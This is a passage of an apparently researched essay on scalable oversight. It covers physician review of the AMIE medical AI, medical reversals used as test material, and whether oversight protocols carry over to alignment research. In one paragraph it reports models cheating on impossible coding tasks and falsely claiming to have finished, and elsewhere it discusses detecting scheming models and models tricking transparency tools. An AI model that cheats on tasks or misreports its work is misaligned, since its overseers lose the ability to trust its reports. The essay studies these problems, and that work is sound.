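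The independent physicians considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3 per cent, they thought the message needed different editing, and in the rest they thought there was not enough information to send one. But they may have judged the edits with a different purpose in mind from the reviewers', because some reviewers edited for billing or for the next doctor, and the independent physicians could not know that.

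Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 60 per cent as long as a physician's full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE wrote much more, and the reviewers found the work tiring. The 40 per cent saving is useful but modest for a system that conducts the whole interview, and it comes from comparing two studies rather than from a randomised comparison.

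Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the results as a contest between AI and clinicians. They designed the workflow around the AI, and physicians learn to share their thoughts with patients as they go, which the rule forbade. None of the clinicians had trained for the task. The reviewers could not contact the patient, though several wanted to. The cases were invented and had known answers, and typed conversations leave out much of a real consultation. A single rater judged whether each interview contained advice, although three raters had agreed on only 80 per cent of replies in earlier dialogues. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

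### AMIE with real patients

No published trial seems to have tested this full arrangement, with the rule against advice and a later sign-off, on real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a primary care practice in Boston chatted with a newer version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. The study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems, and had no comparison group.

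Physicians oversaw the system at two points. A supervising physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen and could stop it if she saw a risk of harm or if the patient became distressed or asked to stop. The physician at the appointment then received the conversation and a summary. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses before any physician had approved them, but it presented these diagnoses as something to discuss with their doctor.

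The supervisors didn't stop any of the 100 conversations, though the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3 per cent. They spoke up three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it treated a past operation as upcoming. Nobody planted any errors, so the study can't show whether the supervisors would have caught a dangerous one. This level of supervision also takes more physician time than an ordinary appointment, because the patient still has to see a doctor afterwards.

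The second check was less reliable. Physicians returned 60 surveys after the appointments, and in 16 of them (27 per cent) they reported that they had not had a chance to read the conversation or the summary. Another 38 appointments had no survey, so the real share may be higher. If an oversight protocol depends on a busy doctor reading a document beforehand, the review will sometimes not happen.

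AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, and its first choice was right in 55. Three internists established the final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks later, without seeing AMIE's output. But a test had confirmed the diagnosis in only 46 cases. In the other 52, it rested on a clinician's judgement, and the clinician at the appointment may have read AMIE's list first, so some of the agreement could be due to AMIE's influence. AMIE did appear somewhat more accurate in those 52 cases, though they may have been easier.

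Independent physicians rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its plans about the same as the doctors', without knowing which were whose. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE's plans went only to the researchers, so this part of the study compares AMIE with the doctors and doesn't test oversight.

### What made physicians check

The dermatology study offers the best clue to why physicians reviewing an AI's work so often agree with it. Physicians deferred more to the AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own opinion, especially if it came with an explanation. A reviewer of g-AMIE's notes works under these conditions, because the case opens with a finished assessment and plan on the screen. Tools that make suggestions during a consultation may have the same problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated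 Primary Care Consultations* tested one that did so while physicians were still questioning the patient, and also reports a sign of overreliance.

Physicians caught errors more reliably when they could compare the model's conclusion with something else. They could check g-AMIE's factual slips against the conversation, and in the second planted-error trial they had a rating from other models. Forming an opinion before seeing the advice seems to work in the same way. Ranked lists and finished drafts gave physicians much less to check against. The evidence on ranked lists is confounded, but g-AMIE's reviewers, who were given finished drafts, approved 93 per cent of its messages and made its diagnoses worse more often than better.

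The obvious next experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers could plant errors of known severity in a tenth of g-AMIE's notes and randomly assign half the reviewers to see the complete draft at once. The other half would read only the conversation and write down their own diagnosis and plan before seeing the draft. The unedited notes would again provide the deference baseline, and researchers would count how many planted errors each group caught. The second group would take longer, perhaps long enough to cancel the 40 per cent saving in physician time that delayed review is supposed to provide.

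## Medical consensus before trial evidence

Medical history gives some idea of how far to trust expert opinion when outcome data are missing, because doctors have often used treatments for years before anyone tested them in a randomised trial. Some of those trials showed that the treatment did nothing, and a few showed that it killed people.

### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

Many heart attack survivors have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. They often feel nothing, and doctors find the beats with a portable monitor. By the 1980s, doctors knew that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Because two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats well, many doctors expected them to save lives.

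The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking the drugs by April 1989 (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*), though some of these patients had more dangerous rhythms. Cardiologists were not unanimous, and about half of those who replied to a survey from the period gave antiarrhythmic drugs of some kind to patients with a recent heart attack and extra beats but few or no symptoms.

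The US government's heart institute set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats prevented deaths. The researchers first gave 2,309 patients one of three drugs and checked the effect on a monitor. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75 per cent). Only these patients, for whom the treatment appeared to work, entered the main trial, where they received either the drug or a placebo at random.

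In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim results. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped the part of the trial testing those two drugs. The final count, summarised by the Heart Rhythm Society, was published in 1991 and based on an average of ten months' follow-up.

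| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers kept testing the third drug, moricizine, which had shown no clear harm in 1989. They stopped in August 1991 because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's copy of the registry record.

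### The stand-in for survival

The doctors had relied on a surrogate outcome, something easy to measure that stands in for the result that matters. Extra heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs could save lives only if the extra beats were a cause of the deaths and the drugs did no greater harm in other ways. The extra beats might just have been a sign of a badly damaged heart.

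The final report could not explain how the drugs killed people. Maloney described one possibility, that a drug can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm. He noted that the drugs' official labels already listed worsened rhythms as a risk, but that advertisements in medical journals had played it down.

The surrogate also failed to identify some helpful drugs. Maloney pointed out that beta blockers, an older type of heart drug, improved survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats. A doctor who chose treatments by how well they suppressed extra beats could have preferred the drugs that killed people to beta blockers.

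Cardiologists were unlikely to notice the mistake quickly from experience. At the trial's death rates, a cardiologist with 30 patients on the drugs would expect two or three deaths in ten months, compared with one if the patients had taken a placebo. More than a quarter of such cardiologists would see one death or none. Those who saw more could reasonably blame the patients' heart attacks, since a single patient's outcome doesn't show what would have happened on the other treatment. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems gave no warning either, because they were about equally common in the drug and placebo groups.

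### Hormones after the menopause

In the 1990s more than one in four American women took oestrogen, alone or with a second hormone (OPB, *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*, 2025). The hormones treated symptoms of the menopause, but doctors also expected them to prevent heart disease and dementia. This belief had better evidence behind it than the belief in the heart drugs, because researchers had counted actual heart attacks. In observational studies, women on hormones had 30 to 50 per cent fewer coronary events.

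The Women's Health Initiative then tested the most common hormone combination in a randomised trial of 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, reported in *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002). The researchers stopped the trial early, after an average of 5.2 years, because the risks exceeded the benefits. Coronary heart disease was about 29 per cent more common on the hormones than on placebo, although overall death rates were similar. One likely reason for the conflict with earlier observational studies is that women who chose hormones were healthier to begin with. Real outcomes can therefore also mislead when treatment isn't randomised.

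Prescriptions then fell sharply among women of all ages, and American labels carried the strongest type of warning. But Manatt's *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy* (2025) notes that the average age in the trial was 63. Many women seek treatment for symptoms more than ten years earlier. In November 2025 the American drug regulator, the FDA, began removing the warnings after a literature review. The trial is still evidence against giving hormones to older women to prevent heart disease, but applying its result to a 50-year-old with hot flushes was another expert judgement that went beyond the evidence.

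### How often trials overturn accepted practice

A medical reversal is a finding that an established practice is no better than an older or lesser alternative, which may be no treatment at all. *A decade of reversal* (Vinay Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* for reversals. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to *JAMA* and the *Lancet*. Members of the same group then surveyed cancer journals in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021).

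| Survey | Studies of established practice | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal*, one journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues, three cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

In the first survey, reversals slightly outnumbered the 138 studies that confirmed established practice. The cancer treatments had been in use for a median of at least nine years before trials overturned them, and one had been in use for 50 years.

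The 40 per cent figure doesn't apply to medical practices in general, because researchers don't randomly select the practices they test. They don't run trials to check whether setting a broken leg is better than leaving it alone, for example. Steven Novella, a neurologist who edits Science-Based Medicine, points out that somebody must already have doubted a practice to think it worth studying, and that leading journals may prefer to publish surprising results. Advisory Board (2013), a healthcare research company, misread the figure when it reported that "About 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective".

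Counting recommendations that medical societies later withdrew gives a much lower number. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* found only 11 such reversals in 129 guidelines, each with at least two editions. This method probably misses many bad practices, because a society may have no reason to withdraw advice that nobody has tested. *The reversal of cardiology practices* reports that only 11 per cent of recommendations in American cardiology guidelines rest on the strongest grade of evidence, while 48 per cent rest on the weakest. Nobody knows what share of untested practices would fail a trial.

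Some of the reversals are doubtful as well. Adam Cifu, who has studied them with Prasad, told UChicago Medicine that in a reversal "the practice never worked". That fairly describes CAST, but Herrera-Perez and colleagues also list a British trial of yearly mammograms from around the age of 40, in which deaths from breast cancer were 17 per cent lower with screening. The plausible range ran from 34 per cent lower to 4 per cent higher, so the trial neither proved a benefit nor ruled out a substantial one. The US Preventive Services Task Force has recommended screening every two years from the age of 40 since 2024.

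### Scoring against a mistaken consensus

An oversight experiment in 1988 could have used debate to ask whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack makes death less likely. One debater would have cited the link between the beats and sudden death, and monitor readings showing that the drugs suppressed the beats. The other would have replied that the beats might only be a sign of damage, that the drugs sometimes caused worse rhythms, and that no trial had measured the drugs' effect on deaths. A judge who found the second debater more convincing would have been right, but she would probably have been marked wrong if a panel of cardiologists had supplied the answer key.

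A larger panel would probably have made the same mistake, since its members would have read the same studies and watched the same monitors.

Scoring answers against expert consensus can badly distort an experiment's results. Suppose the consensus is wrong on 24 of 100 questions about treatment, the share of tested practices that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found overturned. Under one protocol, overseers always end up agreeing with the experts, so they score 100 against expert opinion, although only 76 of their answers are true. Under another protocol, overseers examine the evidence themselves. They answer correctly on 70 of the 76 questions where the experts are right and 12 of the 24 where the experts are wrong, so 82 of their answers are true. They also score 82 against expert opinion, because they lose credit for the 12 questions on which they correctly disagree with the experts but gain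 credit for the 12 on which they repeat the experts' mistakes. The experiment would favour the first protocol by 18 points, even though the second produced six more true answers.

Experimenters who graded answers to written cases against medical consensus, without trial results, would have no way to notice when the consensus was wrong. The consensus may be wrong less often on ordinary questions than on those researchers chose to test, which would make the grades less distorted. But this grading would still penalise overseers for the independent judgement that supervising a superhuman system would require.

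### Reversed practices as test material

No published oversight experiment seems to have used questions on which the medical consensus later changed. Such an experiment could test directly whether a protocol helps people recognise when experts are wrong.

The best source of cases is Herrera-Perez and colleagues' list of medical reversals, particularly the 209 that a systematic review later confirmed. One is thigh-length compression stockings after a stroke. National guidelines recommended them to prevent blood clots in the legs, despite little trial evidence from stroke patients. In 2009 a trial with about 2,500 patients found clots in 10 per cent of those who wore the stockings and 10.5 per cent of those who did not. Side effects were more common with the stockings (5 per cent against 1 per cent).

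The overseer, perhaps a medical student, would receive a file of guidelines and articles published before the trial. The file would contain the original documents because a summary written today might reveal the trial's result. One model would defend the guideline and another would attack it, and the overseer would then estimate the probability that the stockings prevent clots. Other overseers would judge the same file under consultancy or without help.

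About half of the files should concern practices that trials confirmed, so that an overseer can't do well by rejecting every practice. Each file should also include a guideline or survey showing that experts supported the practice at the time, because some of the practices that Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted as established were never widespread.

Nobody could have known the trial's result from the file, so it would be unfair to expect certainty from an overseer. But a good overseer should have less confidence in practices that depend on surrogate outcomes or observational studies. Experimenters could compare the average probability she gives to practices that failed with the average she gives to those that survived. If both averages are 70 per cent, the protocol has not helped her tell the two groups apart. If they are 50 and 75 per cent, it has helped, even though she did not confidently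 predict any reversal.

### Models that know how the story ends

The main difficulty is that a current model's training data almost certainly covers CAST, and probably most of the other reversals on the list. Its debaters would therefore have more than the evidence available in 1988. The one arguing against the drugs would have the trial's result, which supports its side, and might choose its objections to fit it. Instructing the models to ignore the result would not reliably remove this advantage, and a model overseer could answer from its training data. Physicians also know how the famous cases turned out, so lay people or students would be better judges of those.

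Changing the names of the drugs and the disease might keep a model from recognising some of the lesser-known cases. But the model may still recognise the pattern of a drug that looked effective and later proved deadly, and changing the biology would make the old evidence meaningless. A model trained only on text from before the trial would avoid the problem if the dates were reliable. But it would have far less to learn from, and might be too weak to stand in for a system that knows more than its overseer.

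Researchers could compromise by using an older model. Herrera-Perez and colleagues' counts, which cover 15 years of *JAMA* and the *Lancet* but only seven of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, imply that the three journals together publish about 36 reversals a year. If that rate has held, they have published roughly 85 since May 2024, when the training data for OpenAI's o3 ended. Researchers would still have to find these reversals, and systematic reviews would have confirmed few of them so far.

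The cleanest solution is to use trials that have not finished, because neither the models nor the people could know the answers. Registries list these trials years in advance, and the same three journals publish more than 100 trials of established practice a year. Experimenters could collect overseers' verdicts now and score them as the results appear. They would have to wait a year or more for enough results, and start with more questions than they planned to use, because some trials finish late and others are inconclusive.

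## Carrying the results to fields without outcome data

Once an unfinished medical trial ends, experimenters can score overseers against its result. But safety researchers mainly want protocols for questions that no result will settle, or that will be settled too late. One example is conceptual research on AI alignment, such as working out whether a model that behaves honestly in every test would still do so once it had the power to take control. Another is moral advice. A woman may ask whether to move her father, who has dementia, into the kind of care home he once said he never wanted to live in, and no record will show whether she chose correctly. A third is policy whose effects take decades, such as a pension reform that has to keep the system solvent in 2060.

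These fields lack outcome data for different reasons. The pension reform's results will arrive after the people who designed it have retired, and nobody will see how the country would have fared without the reform. In alignment research, the decisive observation may be too dangerous to make. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can safely give an advanced AI the chance to cause serious harm just to see whether it does. In the care home case, people don't agree on what would make an answer right.

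### What truth does in a medical experiment

A biopsy result lets experimenters score an overseer's verdict, and so compare protocols. Without such outcomes, experimenters can still record how often overseers agree with the model, how confident overseers are and whether they found the exchange helpful, but none of these can replace accuracy. For example, it took known answers to show that searching the web made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

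Experts also need to find out whether their judgements were right in order to improve. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) says that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment contains reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. The two psychologists agreed on these conditions although they had expected to disagree, since Daniel Kahneman was known for studying the flaws in human judgement and Gary Klein for studying the skill of people such as fire commanders. One of their examples is nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew, but the cues were real and they had seen enough sick babies to learn them.

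Kahneman and Klein describe medicine as an environment of "fairly high validity", meaning that what a doctor can observe is reliably related to what happens next. They rate the validity of long-term political forecasting as close to zero, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. A pensions expert with 30 years' experience may never have had a fair chance to learn which reforms work over that length of time. Feedback can also mislead, as in their example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

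A sandwiching experiment in a field without outcome data would have no trustworthy experts to check the result. This argument is weaker for slow, explicit reasoning, because Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition. A philosopher who spends a month on an argument can find mistakes in it without feedback from the world. But she may struggle to tell whether she has found them all, and Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's own confidence is an unreliable guide.

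Researchers also use outcomes to correct the books that overseers and experts consult. A trial that counted deaths overturned the belief that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from nineteenth-century physics, when it was widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. An 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory forced physicists to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this kind of correction, because a developer might deploy a dangerous system based on a mistaken safety assessment before anyone found the mistake.

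They also imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own), but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. An example with invented numbers shows how much the shared theory matters. Suppose that the model is as likely to be scheming as not, that a safe model would pass the test in every paper, and that a scheming one would pass each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten about once in 1,000 tries, so a model that passes them all has about a 0.1 per cent chance of scheming. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that a scheming model would pass every test if it is. The same ten passes then leave about a 9 per cent chance that the model is scheming.

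A model learns from what people have written, so what it learns also depends on how true that writing is. A commenter on Cotra's proposal described two possibilities for GPT-3. It might contain a good picture of medicine and of how various people get it wrong, in which case a clever protocol could extract the accurate part. Or it might contain only many statements about health, with nothing to separate good advice from nonsense. In that case, the commenter thought the project was basically doomed unless someone supplied the truth from outside.

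Current models' results on exams and confirmed cases suggest that they have learned more than what people tend to write about medicine. Medical writing contains many errors, but patient outcomes have led to the correction of some of them, so a model that learns from it also learns something about which treatments work. Nobody can check a model's views about pensions in 2060 or the behaviour of future AI systems against outcomes, so it may have learned only what people tend to write about those subjects.

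### The argument over Cotra's proposal

Researchers began arguing about whether results would carry over as soon as Cotra published her proposal in 2021. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, liked sandwiching because it directly addressed what he considered the most likely alignment failure, in which people get something that looks good to them but isn't. But he thought there was an 80 per cent chance that nobody would solve it in a way that works across fields without first making major conceptual progress.

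His reason was that people have faced the same problem for centuries. A business owner who needs a contract doesn't know the law, and her lawyer doesn't know what she wants the contract to do. Wentworth expected that an owner who was also a contract expert would usually get a much better contract. He had seen the same thing with product designers and engineers, and with mortgage salesmen and their customers.

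Cotra disagreed that everyone would probably fail to solve the problem. She replied that few people had worked on it, so nobody knew whether it was fairly easy or very hard, and that attempts to solve it might produce the conceptual progress Wentworth thought necessary. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested that the business owner might do as well as an expert if she could study the relevant law for a year. That is impractical in ordinary life, but a large team of AI copies might achieve something similar by splitting up the work. Wentworth saw no reason to expect that many people who each think briefly would match one person who thinks for a long time.

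In later experiments with modern models, lay people have mostly failed to beat the deference baseline, which gives Wentworth some support. But researchers have run only a few such experiments, mostly with simple protocols, so the question remains open. His own examples are also less discouraging than they first appear, because most business owners do get a usable contract. They manage this partly by comparing lawyers' reputations, which depend on what happened to earlier clients. In alignment research, there may be no earlier clients whose outcomes could inform such reputations.

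Another commenter objected that medicine was too easy a case. People largely agree on how to judge medical advice, and a model succeeds if it tells them what a good doctor would, but they don't agree on how to judge moral advice. The commenter imagined crowd workers who mostly oppose abortion supervising a model, with experts who mostly support abortion rights checking the result. It is hard to see why success should mean that the workers train the model to give the experts' opinion. If the same method, applied to the experts, produced a conclusion that horrified them, it is also unclear whether they should accept it as an improvement on their own judgement.

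Wentworth replied that disputed moral questions have little to do with whether advanced AI turns out well. He argued that most human values are too obvious for anyone to mention. For example, a machine asked to fill a cauldron shouldn't flood the room. If an AI were stuck on the questions that divide ethicists, he thought, most of the problem would already be solved. This is a reasonable answer about catastrophe, but it doesn't help the woman whose father has dementia.

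The contrast with medicine is also less sharp than the commenter suggested, because the specialists who reviewed comatose patients often disagreed about the chances of recovery. But they were all trying to estimate the same thing, and better data could in principle narrow their disagreement, whereas it would not settle whether a parent's earlier wish should outweigh his safety now.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the central problem was that GPT-3 clearly had medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model use it. He was more hopeful about methods that look for that knowledge inside the model than about those that give the model better feedback. Evan Hubinger, also at the institute, considered such transparency research the most valuable direction in standard machine learning. He added that researchers should use transparency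 tools during training to prevent a model from ever trying to trick the tools, because it would be too late to intervene after that.

A transparency tool that reveals whether a model believes its own advice would be useful in any field. But researchers would have to test it on questions where they already knew the answer, so they would still have to ask whether it is also accurate in fields without outcome data.

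Yudkowsky did see a use for sandwiching. He thought researchers could test whether a method stops a model from fooling easily fooled people by having people who are harder to fool check the answers, provided they didn't try too many times or use too capable a system. As an example of trying too many times, if researchers test 20 versions of a protocol, each on a different set of 100 questions, and every version has a true accuracy of 70 per cent, the best will typically score about 79 per cent by luck. In medicine, a new set of questions would expose the mistake, but no such set exists for moral advice.

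### Checking a protocol in one field and using it in another

The best reply to these doubts is that researchers need the correct answers to validate a protocol, not to run it. A laboratory checks its scales with known weights, then uses them on objects of unknown weight. In sandwiching, the overseers already work without the answers. Researchers could find a protocol that works on patients with biopsies and then apply it to questions that have no equivalent of a biopsy.

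Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, rely on this reasoning themselves. They doubt that current protocols can supervise AI systems doing alignment research, but most of the studies they recommend use substitute tasks with known answers. These are either tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't (the sandwiching condition) or research that people completed after a model's training cutoff.

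The reply works only if the protocol performs about as well in the new field, as scales do when they weigh a different object. Suppose medical experiments show that overseers who use a certain protocol accept 90 per cent of a model's right answers and reject 60 per cent of its wrong ones. They then use the protocol on alignment research and accept 80 per cent of the model's answers. If the same rates apply, the model's accuracy p must satisfy

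0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.8,

so p is 80 per cent. Of the answers that overseers accept, 90 per cent are right (0.72 out of 0.80). Researchers have learned how accurate the model is without knowing a single correct answer.

But suppose that, in the new field, overseers reject only 30 per cent of the wrong answers. They would also accept 80 per cent of all answers if the model were right just half the time, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.8. Only 56 per cent of the accepted answers would then be right. The overseers would see the same acceptance rate in both cases and could not tell from anything in the field which case they were in. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about training a model on easy tasks in the hope that it will do well on hard ones, since no one can measure how well performance carries over to a task they can't score.

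Overseers will probably reject fewer wrong answers in fields without outcome data than in medicine. A critic can cite a trial to dispute a claim about a drug, but can usually cite only another argument to dispute a theory about future AI. The critic may also know less, having learned from a literature that was never checked against outcomes. And models may behave differently on tasks they can't do. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29 per cent of samples to have finished. Researchers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible. Predicting a pension system's finances in 2060 may also be impossible, but an overseer can't be sure.

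Omissions are another difficulty. In a later discussion, Wentworth observed that he can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper lacks a particular idea, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Overseers of medical advice face the same problem, but if a doctor forgets a test, the patient may come back sicker, which reveals the omission.

Some kinds of checking need no outcome data in any field. An overseer can notice that a model has contradicted itself, misquoted a source or drawn a conclusion that doesn't follow, and an opponent in a debate can point out these faults as easily in ethics as in surgery. A protocol should carry over fairly well to fields without outcome data if it helps mainly by exposing such faults, but not if it helps mainly by supplying facts.

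In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more optimistic case. He sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The first aims to improve a single number, such as a model's error rate. The second is ordinary science, where people use experiments and mathematics to decide which ideas are right. The third, which he calls conceptual research, includes philosophy and forecasts about the distant future. There people can only think and argue, and he considers humanity's record of reaching agreement much weaker.

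Much alignment research, however, is experimental. Carlsmith thinks AI systems could safely do a great deal of it, and that researchers could use their work to test and improve ways of overseeing conceptual research. His goal is also only to get research as good as that of the best human experts, which requires less than full oversight of superhuman systems. Even so, he doubts that a huge team of average crowd workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, no matter how they divided the work or how many debates they heard.

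He also suggests ways to create known answers where few exist. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and test whether a protocol helps. They could have models forecast events that happened after their training data ended. Or they could build a simulated civilisation, ask what will happen in it or what a policy would do, and then run it forward.

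Each of these methods partly makes up for the missing outcome data. Planted mistakes are limited to the kinds that researchers can think of. Forecasts that resolve within a year or two provide little evidence about a pension reform's effects in 2060. Researchers could test longer-range forecasts by training a model only on much older text, but this is expensive and gives a weaker model. A simulation has a definite answer, but it includes only what its designers chose, and real policies often fail because of something nobody considered.

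### Evidence from more than one field

No published experiment seems to have validated a protocol with human overseers on medical questions and then applied it unchanged in another field. Some have used one protocol in several fields, as Recchia and colleagues did with surgery, law and Lojban. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debate beat consultancy on every task, but its advantage over an unaided judge varied from task to task. Which of two protocols works better may therefore carry over to a new field more reliably than how much either one helps.

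Other results also vary between tasks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tests whether one model's uncertainty about another model's answer can reveal errors without an answer key. On trivia questions, checkers were more useful the further they exceeded the answering model in ability (a correlation of 0.63). On MMLU exam questions, the correlation was only 0.12, which chance could easily explain, and the best checkers were models of the same size from a different family. A researcher who had studied only MMLU might have concluded that overseers need no extra knowledge, which the trivia results contradict.

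Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, approach the problem mathematically. In their protocol, a person questions a model's claim through a series of small checks and accepts it once it has passed enough of them. They prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit, however the model behaves. The proof requires a known limit on how often a false claim can pass a check and on how often the person makes a mistake. In their example, an organiser checks a conference timetable for conflicts. If it must meet 20 requirements and she checks one at random, a faulty timetable has at least a one in 20 chance of failing.

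The guarantee carries over to any field that can supply those limits. But it applies only to claims that are definitely true or false, which excludes much moral advice. Nobody knows, either, how often a bad argument about future AI would pass a random check. Zhang and colleagues also report simulations, with no human participants, in which one model questioned another about graduate-level science and a broader set of very hard expert questions. The answers the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and pairs of models, but not for others.

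### Working with less truth

Some researchers have tried to reduce how much ground truth an evaluation needs. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks too broad for any one expert by using complementary labels, which identify a wrong answer instead of the right one. For example, a heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can be sure it isn't heart failure.

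Labels that only rule out a wrong answer can still be used to estimate how often a model is wrong. Suppose each question has five options, and an expert rules out one of the four wrong ones at random. A model that is wrong 20 per cent of the time will choose the ruled-out option in about 5 per cent of cases. Researchers can therefore multiply that rate by four to estimate the model's error rate, without learning the right answer to any question. The estimate is less precise than one from full labels, and it is biased if experts tend to rule out options that nobody would choose. The method also requires experts who can reliably identify a wrong option, so it would work better for a complicated medical case than for a moral dilemma.

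Another approach is to judge arguments instead of conclusions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combines three tests of reasoning in areas that lack practical feedback from experiments. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the main test contains 560 short texts that each defend a position in a subject such as philosophy, decision theory or AI safety, with 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated the arguments, and a model scores well if its ratings correlate with theirs. Anthropic has also worked on measuring how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, and notes that such evaluations often depend on subjective human judgement.

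This is sensible, because people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree that an argument for it is bad. But the tests use the judgments of a small number of experts in place of the truth. With 2,140 ratings for 1,461 arguments, at least 782 arguments, more than half, have a rating from only one expert. A model would lose credit for recognising a flaw the expert had missed, just as an overseer would for rejecting a mistaken medical consensus. The tests are more useful for finding models that can't follow such arguments at all than for showing that a model reasons better than the experts.

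### A transfer test

An experiment could partly answer whether medical results carry over. Researchers would choose a protocol using medical questions with confirmed answers and record every detail, including the instructions, the time limit and the number of rounds. They would check it once on new medical questions, then apply it unchanged to law, science, and medical questions without outcomes.

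The fields should differ in how well feedback on whether they were right has trained their experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found expertise among physicists and mathematicians but poor performance among court judges. Physicians fell into both groups because they are skilled at some tasks and not at others. For science, experimenters could use the results of studies that finished after the model's training ended. For law, they could use appeals decided after that date, although a legal answer is correct partly because a court has the authority to decide it, and a higher court may overturn the ruling.

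A pilot should also select equally hard questions, with similar deference baselines and similar unaided scores, because the deference baseline is harder to beat where the model is more accurate. The existing collection of expert-marked arguments in surgery, contract law and evidence law would be a convenient place to start, because the same models wrote all of them in the same format.

End-of-life choices would test the protocol on questions that have no full answer. Suppose an elderly man with failing lungs may soon need a ventilator, and the overseer has to decide whether his doctors should offer it. Part of the question is factual, such as how many patients like him leave hospital alive. Another part depends on what he would accept in return for more time. If he can still speak, researchers can ask him and keep his reply from the overseer and the model, which provides a partial check on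 advice about his wishes. Researchers could also test how well overseers judge the moral argument by planting flaws in it, as Carlsmith suggests. For example, an argument might rely on an advance directive that the man wrote about a different illness.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No benefit on the new medical questions | The original result was luck, or the protocol fitted the first set of questions too closely |
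| Benefit in medicine only | The protocol depends on something particular to medicine, such as a large body of trials to cite |
| Benefit in medicine and science but not law | The protocol helps when an overseer can check a claim against measurements |
| Benefit in all three, but overseers miss the planted flaws in end-of-life arguments | The protocol helps people establish facts, not weigh reasons |
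| Benefit in all three, and overseers find the planted flaws | The protocol probably exposes bad reasoning in general |

Only the last result would give much support for using the protocol on alignment research or moral advice. Even then, three fields are a small sample. A protocol that worked in only half of all fields would pass in three randomly chosen ones about one time in eight. The three fields also would not be chosen at random, since experimenters can include only fields with some known answers, which the target fields lack.

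The test would also require many verdicts. Suppose debate improves accuracy over consultancy by ten percentage points in medicine and by five in law. To show that the benefit is smaller in law, researchers would need about 1,400 verdicts for each protocol in each field, or 5,600 altogether. At ten minutes a verdict, that is more than 900 hours of overseers' time. Detecting that the benefit had disappeared entirely would take fewer verdicts.

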